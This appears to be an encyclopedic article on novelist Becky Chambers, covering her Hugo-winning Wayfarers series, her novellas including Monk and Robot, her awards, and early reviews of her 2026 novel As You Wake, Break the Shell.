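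Hugo voters rank the finalists, and in each round the finalist with the fewest votes is eliminated and its votes pass to those voters' next choices. Nicholas Whyte, who helped to administer the 2019 awards, published the figures in his blog post *2019 Hugos in detail, and reflections on the viability of Best Fanzine*. Wayfarers beat Charles Stross's *The Laundry Files* in the last round by 1,003 votes to 785, or 56 per cent to 44. It had also led on first preferences, although Yoon Ha Lee's *Machineries of Empire* had received more nominations. According to the Hugo Awards' *2019 Hugo Awards*, 3,097 people voted in at least one category, so about a third of them voted for Wayfarers in the last round.

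The Scottish writer Jack Deighton (2019), in *2019 Hugo Awards*, wrote that the Best Series result showed the Hugos to be "little more than a popularity contest". The awards are by design a popularity contest among people who care enough about science fiction to pay for a vote. The result is good evidence that Chambers had won over those readers since her first novel, but it doesn't show whether Roberts was right about her plots.

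Wayfarers was the third series to win the Hugo Award for Best Series, although Liptak's introduction to his 2021 interview says that Chambers won the "inaugural" award. Two series by Lois McMaster Bujold won before it: the *Vorkosigan Saga* in 2017 (Locus, *2017 Hugo and Campbell Awards Winners*, 2017) and *World of the Five Gods* in 2018 (The Hugo Awards, *2018 Hugo Awards*). Seattle Worldcon 2025's *Nominations Eligibility* also lists both before Wayfarers among the past winners, which cannot compete again. The 2017 award was a one-off trial, according to Fancyclopedia's *Best Series Hugo*, and the category became permanent in 2018, so Wayfarers was the second winner under the permanent rules.

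*The Galaxy, and the Ground Within* won the Red Tentacle, the Kitschies' prize for best novel, according to The Bookseller's *Chambers, Leichter, Lloyd and Comma Press recognised at Kitschies*. The prize was for books from 2021, but Science Fiction Awards Database's *The Kitschies 2022* dates the award to 13 October 2022. SF Encyclopedia uses 2021 in its entry on Chambers and 2022 in its list of Kitschies winners. *Record of a Spaceborn Few* had been a finalist for the same prize but lost to Madeline Miller's *Circe*.

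### Why she stopped at four

Chambers told ActuSF in 2017 that she would write "a few more books" in the Wayfarers universe, and in 2018 she told Barnes & Noble that there were many more corners of the galaxy she wanted to explore. She wrote only one more Wayfarers novel.

Chambers told Liptak that by 2021 nothing further in the Wayfarers setting was "grabbing me by the collar". She had begun inventing it at 20 and was now 36. Knowing its rules made each new book easier to start, but she was also tied to decisions she had made more than ten years earlier and would no longer make. She had based *The Long Way* on the space opera she grew up with, keeping its money, armed forces and colonies along with its crowded spaceports. While writing *The Galaxy, and the Ground Within*, she argued with her 20-year-old self about which of these a story about space needed, and concluded that it needed none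 of them. She left open a return to the Wayfarers universe, but wanted to start from scratch somewhere else.

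## Novellas, Monk and Robot, and a new series, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, after years of work on the Wayfarers books, Chambers took a break from the series, to which she later returned, to "cleanse [her] palate" with something shorter and more realistic. She wrote *To Be Taught, If Fortunate*, a novella that Hodder published in 2019. She discussed it at length with Mat Kaplan in *Book Club Edition* (2026), a podcast interview for The Planetary Society, an American organisation that promotes space exploration, and called the novella a love letter to that work.

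### Four scientists and a question for Earth

In the 22nd century, four astronauts leave Earth to study life on an icy moon and three planets about 15 light years away. Ariadne, the engineer, tells the story. Chikondi is a biologist, Elena a meteorologist and Jack a geologist. They have no wormholes and meet no talking aliens. Their ship reaches about half the speed of light and they sleep between worlds, so they know when they leave that they will never see their families again. Chambers was used to stories that send loners into space. She gave her astronauts loving families because she thought the choice to go meant more if they had a full life to give up.

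The crew survive through "somaforming", small genetic changes that suit their bodies to each new world. These let them withstand radiation, for example, or make antifreeze in their blood. Chambers got the idea from a scientist who spoke at a conference in Hong Kong about treating survival in space as a problem for biology instead of engineering. She later called the scientist's lab several times to ask what changes would be reasonable to expect. Her biggest liberty with the science was to let the astronauts draw energy from radiation.

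It is her only book in the first person. She prefers a close third person and tried to switch to it, but the story kept coming out in Ariadne's voice. She eventually gave in and asked herself why Ariadne would be writing this down. She decided it was a message home, and that gave her the rest of the book.

Each world tests the crew's wish to observe without doing harm. On Mirabilis, a planet crowded with life, an animal gets into the ship. The crew can't keep it and don't dare release it, so Chikondi has to kill it. Chambers called the scene her personal nightmare. On Opera, screaming creatures cling to the hull and keep the crew awake for months. When the ship finally takes off, Ariadne is glad that the creatures will die, and soon afterwards she almost lets herself out of the airlock. Chambers wanted to show that even astronauts lash out and make mistakes if they go without what any animal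 needs. She took up the same idea, far more gently, in her next two books.

The crew make their main discovery on Votum, the last planet. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed DNA sugars, but the crew find life with the opposite handedness. Chambers picked this discovery because it would thrill evolutionary biologists and mean nothing to almost everyone else.

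The novella therefore gives an unusually demanding answer to her university friend's question about why anyone should care about space. Advocates of space exploration often list its practical benefits, but Chambers's astronauts have none to offer. Ariadne tells Earth that they have found nothing to sell and nowhere to settle, and have "satisfied nothing but curiosity, gained nothing but knowledge", which she considers the noblest goals there are.

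Chambers did also make the case easier by having the organisation behind the mission run on voluntary donations, some from very rich people and some from people who gave up their beer money. She based this partly on LightSail, a spacecraft that the Planetary Society paid for with contributions from the public. Nobody in the novella has to fund the mission, which weakens the complaint that the money should have gone to something more urgent. Real space agencies depend mostly on taxes and have to justify themselves to people who would rather not pay.

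Near the end, the crew learn that a disaster has crippled technology on Earth. They send a message asking whether they should come home or explore further, then go to sleep until somebody replies, which may be never. Kaplan told Chambers that he had wanted to yell at them not to do it. She agreed that it was not the most scientifically responsible choice, but said she wanted readers to answer the question for themselves. The decision fits the crew's belief that the people who sent them should have a say in what happens next, though it is a strange one for four people who have just defended curiosity so well.

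### Two solarpunk novellas

In July 2018, Tor.com's publishing arm announced that it had commissioned two solarpunk novellas from Chambers. Solarpunk is a young branch of science fiction about futures in which people thrive within nature's limits. She continued the Wayfarers novels in the meantime. *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* came out in July 2021, a few months after the last Wayfarers novel, and *A Prayer for the Crown-Shy* followed in July 2022. Together the novellas are known as Monk and Robot.

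The books are set on Panga, an inhabited moon that once had factories full of robots. A few centuries before the story begins, the robots all became conscious for unknown reasons. The humans offered them a place in society, but the robots politely declined, saying they would rather observe the world without people, and walked off into the wilderness. Under an agreement called the Parting Promise, the humans left them alone. Since then, the humans have given up their old industries and built a sustainable society. Everyone knows the robots exist, but nobody alive has seen one.

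Panga's people have scaled back and let much of their land go wild again, but they still have electronic devices and good medicine. Chambers explained the thinking behind this to Sarah Wendell in a 2021 interview for Smart Podcast, Trashy Books. She said she had "a bone to pick" with the idea that nature and technology are opposites. In her view, people are animals and technology is only their tools, so even a concrete street without a tree is part of an ecosystem. She objected to endless growth and to industries that use up what they depend on, and thought people could abandon both without giving up technology.

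Sibling Dex, the monk of the series title, serves the God of Small Comforts. Dex, who is referred to as "they" in the books, leaves Panga's only city to become a tea monk. They travel between villages with a wagon, listen to people's troubles and mix a tea to suit each person. They are bad at it at first. Chambers wanted to show that care is a skill that takes work, and that even kind people have to learn it. Dex becomes very good at the job and is often exhausted by the end of the day.

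### What people need

Dex is successful but restless, and sets off into the wilderness without quite knowing why. There they meet Mosscap, the first robot to contact humans in centuries. Mosscap is "wild-built", assembled from the parts of earlier robots, and has never met a person. It has volunteered to find out how humans are getting on without robots, and its one question for them is what people need.

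In *A Psalm for the Wild-Built*, Dex cannot answer this even for themself. They have friends, comfort and useful work, and are ashamed that these are not enough. Dex and Mosscap travel to an abandoned monastery, talking about how humans and robots differ. There, Dex admits that they are still unhappy and feel they ought to have a purpose. Mosscap replies that no other living thing has to justify its existence by being useful, and that it doesn't see why Dex should.

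Strange Horizons described *A Prayer for the Crown-Shy* as an inversion of the first book, because Mosscap is now the stranger and Dex the guide. The pair go from town to town so that Mosscap can ask more people its question. Molly Templeton points out in her Tor.com essay *Becky Chambers' Books Give Us Permission to Be Human* (2022) that most of them ask for help with small, practical things. Panga already provides the necessities, so Mosscap has to work out how to ask what people need once they have those, and whether they need anything more. It also has to consider what a robot needs.

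The second book therefore tests the consoling speech that Mosscap gives at the monastery in the first. Mosscap had met only one human when it gave the speech, and it does not need food or sleep. In the towns, it hears from people with chores, families and old disappointments, who do not agree on an answer. Dex, who has heard the speech, is still tired. Chambers leaves the question open, as she did in *To Be Taught*, although nobody's life depends on the answer here.

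Her own view is clearer in the religion she invented for Panga. Its gods include one for mysteries, which cover the arts and the sciences, and one for constructs, which are everything people make, from tools to society. People spend their lives trying to understand the world and building things in it, and according to a saying in the book, comfort gives them "the strength to do both". Chambers told Wendell that Western societies treat rest and comfort as luxuries that people have to earn, and that she wanted to "double and triple down" on the idea that they are necessities. She also thought that care should start with a question like Mosscap's, because one person may need to talk and another to be left alone.

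### Comfort for adults and the hopepunk label

Chambers wrote the first book partly to see whether she could write something for adults that was as soothing as the programmes she watched when tired. She and her friends kept meaning to watch acclaimed new television dramas, but were so worn out that they put on cartoons, cooking shows and old favourites instead. She enjoyed these, but the children's programmes were not about anyone her age.

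Brianna Best (2023), in *Review of A Psalm for the Wild-Built*, linked the book to readers' need for comfort during the Covid-19 pandemic. That need may well explain some of the book's success, but it did not inspire the book, which was commissioned almost two years before the pandemic. The tiredness that Chambers described to Wendell went back about five years.

The writer and critic Amal El-Mohtar liked the book's optimism but found some moments jarring, because Dex's troubles seemed to belong to our world and not to a society as generous as Panga. The criticism is reasonable, since Dex behaves like an overworked professional of 2021 and it is hard to see who on Panga would have taught them that they must earn their rest. But Chambers was writing for people who had been taught that, and Dex's conversations with Mosscap depend on Dex being uneasy.

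Reviewers often call these books hopepunk. The writer Alexandra Rowland coined the word in 2017 as the opposite of grimdark, for fiction that treats hope and kindness as forms of resistance. A book can be both hopepunk and solarpunk, since hopepunk describes an attitude and solarpunk describes the kind of future in a story.

Chambers summed up *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* for Wendell as "a solarpunk science fantasy". In 2026, one of Kaplan's listeners asked what had given her the hope to write *To Be Taught*. Her answer came close to Rowland's definition of hopepunk, though she did not use the word. She said she had written the book in anger at where she saw support for science heading, and was still angry. She doesn't necessarily feel hopeful when she writes about hopeful futures, but does it to give herself hope, and called it "my way of resisting the fear". She compared herself to someone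 handing out water and orange slices at a marathon, with scientists and the people who fight for their funding as the runners.

The label therefore suits her reasons for writing better than it suits Monk and Robot. Nobody on Panga is resisting anything, because their ancestors dealt with the factories long ago.

### A Hugo, a Locus Award and a declined nomination

*A Psalm for the Wild-Built* won the Hugo Award for best novella in Chicago on 4 September 2022, according to The Hugo Awards' *2022 Hugo Awards Announced* (2022). Locus' *Complete 2022 Hugo Voting* (2022) reports that the book had a big lead in nominations and a solid one in first preferences, and stayed ahead through all six rounds of counting. Adrian Tchaikovsky's *Elder Race* came second. This was Chambers's second Hugo from six nominations. Another of her nominated works, *The Galaxy, and the Ground Within*, finished fourth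 for best novel the same night.

*A Prayer for the Crown-Shy* won the 2023 Locus Award for best novella. Both Monk and Robot books were finalists for the Nebula Award, which professional science-fiction writers vote for. In 2025 the pair won Germany's Kurd Lasswitz Prize for foreign works.

Accounts differ on whether *A Prayer for the Crown-Shy* was a Hugo nominee as well. It received enough nominations to be a finalist, but Chambers declined the place, as Locus' *2023 Hugo, Lodestar, and Astounding Voting* (2024) reports from the official statistics. The Hugo Awards' *2023 Hugo Awards* therefore does not include it among the six novellas listed. Seanan McGuire's *Where the Drowned Girls Go* took the place and won the award.

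The 2023 Hugo Awards, held in Chengdu, China, became notorious because the administrators had ruled several popular nominees ineligible without explanation. Those rulings can hardly have been why Chambers declined, since they only became public with the statistics in January 2024, long after her decision. Another author, S. B. Divya, had publicly refused two nominations that year, and some fans assumed that others had declined in political protest. File 770's *2023 Hugo Nomination Report Has Unexplained Ineligibility Rulings; Also Reveals Who Declined* found no evidence that any of the other refusals, including Chambers's, was a protest.

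### Four years without a new book

Chambers published no new book between July 2022 and October 2026. In January 2024 she told readers of her newsletter, in *Limited illustrated edition of The Long Way to a Small, Angry Planet* (2024), that she was taking a break from the public side of her job. She had interrupted the break to announce a new edition of her first novel, which she had formatted for e-readers herself ten years earlier. The Folio Society, a British publisher of expensive illustrated books, produced 750 copies with colour artwork by Zoë van Dijk and a new introduction by Chambers, and both signed every copy.

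The next announcement was also of older work, a single volume of the two novellas. *Monk and Robot omnibus, and some other tidbits* (2025) gave its publication date as 6 May 2025. In the same newsletter, from late April, Chambers said she was a few weeks from finishing a new book. It probably took longer or needed more revision, because in August she was still calling it a book in progress. In *Worldcon schedule and Seattle events!* (2025), she said she would attend the World Science Fiction Convention in person for the first time in several years, and would quite likely read from the new book at another event in Seattle.

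Chambers announced *As You Wake, Break the Shell* on 6 March 2026 in *At long last, a new book* (2026), describing it as the first of a pair in a new setting and maybe the most personal thing she had written. In the author's note at the end, she explains that she had struggled to write at all after her brother's death, according to Lydia Harris's review, *As You Wake, Break the Shell, by Becky Chambers* (2026).

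### As You Wake, Break the Shell

Harper Voyager published the novel *As You Wake, Break the Shell* in America on 13 October 2026, according to NetGalley, and Hachette UK gives 22 October for the British edition. At 480 pages, it is Chambers's longest book.

It begins on Fortune, a colony planet with a poisonous atmosphere. Harris explains that in this future anyone may found a colony and will get the supplies to start it, but the colonists must then look after themselves and can rejoin the other worlds only if they work out space travel on their own. Fortune's pilots travel through space by bonding with rorquals, alien animals that live there. Cora flies one called Colibri to fetch water for the colony, and the bond has given her a dangerous illness. If she seeks treatment, she may lose both her licence and Colibri. Signy, a reclusive botanist, can print the medicine Cora needs, but her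 workshop is illegal.

In *As you Wake, Break the Shell*, the Spanish reviewer Leticia (2026) most enjoyed the reason Signy has to break the law. Fortune's crops are proprietary and seedless, to keep their genetics under control in a small closed environment. The rule makes sense for the colony as a whole, but it stops people from growing plants that a few of them may need to survive.

Chambers alternates between two periods of the love story. Chapter 1 is followed by Chapter 764, as a Locus reviewer noted in *As You Wake, Break the Shell* (2026), an early post on the blog Random Alex. In the early chapters, Cora and Signy meet and fall in love. In the later ones, they are a settled couple on Cypsela, where they can live in the open air, according to *À ton éveil, fends la cosse* from L'Atalante, the publisher of the French translation. The numbering implies that the book skips more than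 700 chapters of their life between the two periods.

Chambers had told Kaplan that the book had a "really funky format" and that she expected people to love parts of it and loathe others. The first reviews matched her prediction. Harris, who had read and adored all the Wayfarers and Monk and Robot books that year, saw little purpose in the double timeline, which reveals within a few pages that the couple will be happy and so removes the suspense from a book mostly about their romance. She found almost no plot until the last tenth, when the stakes rose sharply. She also thought the two women were too perfect to be believable, since they communicate flawlessly and settle every problem easily. Harris mostly enjoyed the book, admired the rorquals and the more poetic prose, and warned readers that she doesn't much like romance.

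Realms of My Mind's *AS YOU WAKE, BREAK THE SHELL by Becky Chambers* (2026) gave the novel four stars out of five and came to the opposite conclusion about suspense, praising Chambers for creating tension despite a guaranteed happy ending. This view is defensible, because the later chapters reveal that Cora and Signy stay together, but not how they got from a stranded colony to another world or what they lost along the way. That is enough to keep some readers curious, though it won't satisfy those who, like Harris, wanted more conflict between the couple.

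Some of the praise came from outside Chambers's established fans. The reviewer at Random Alex had given up on *The Long Way*, perhaps because they were in the mood for big space adventures at the time, but called the new book brilliant. Leticia, who says every Chambers book warms her heart, thought it might be the essence of "cozy" science fiction and more rigorous than much of the competition.

The most irritated reviewer, writing on the blog Necromancy Never Pays (2026), had expected *As You Wake, Break the Shell* to be fun and found it "annoying as hell" as well. The reviewer found the jumps between chapters needlessly confusing and thought two likeable characters, an old man and a young girl, disappeared only so that readers would miss them. The reviewer also disliked the cliffhanger and wondered how many more books the story would need. Chambers has promised only one more. This is her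 first full-length novel to make readers wait for the ending, since each of her Wayfarers novels can stand alone.
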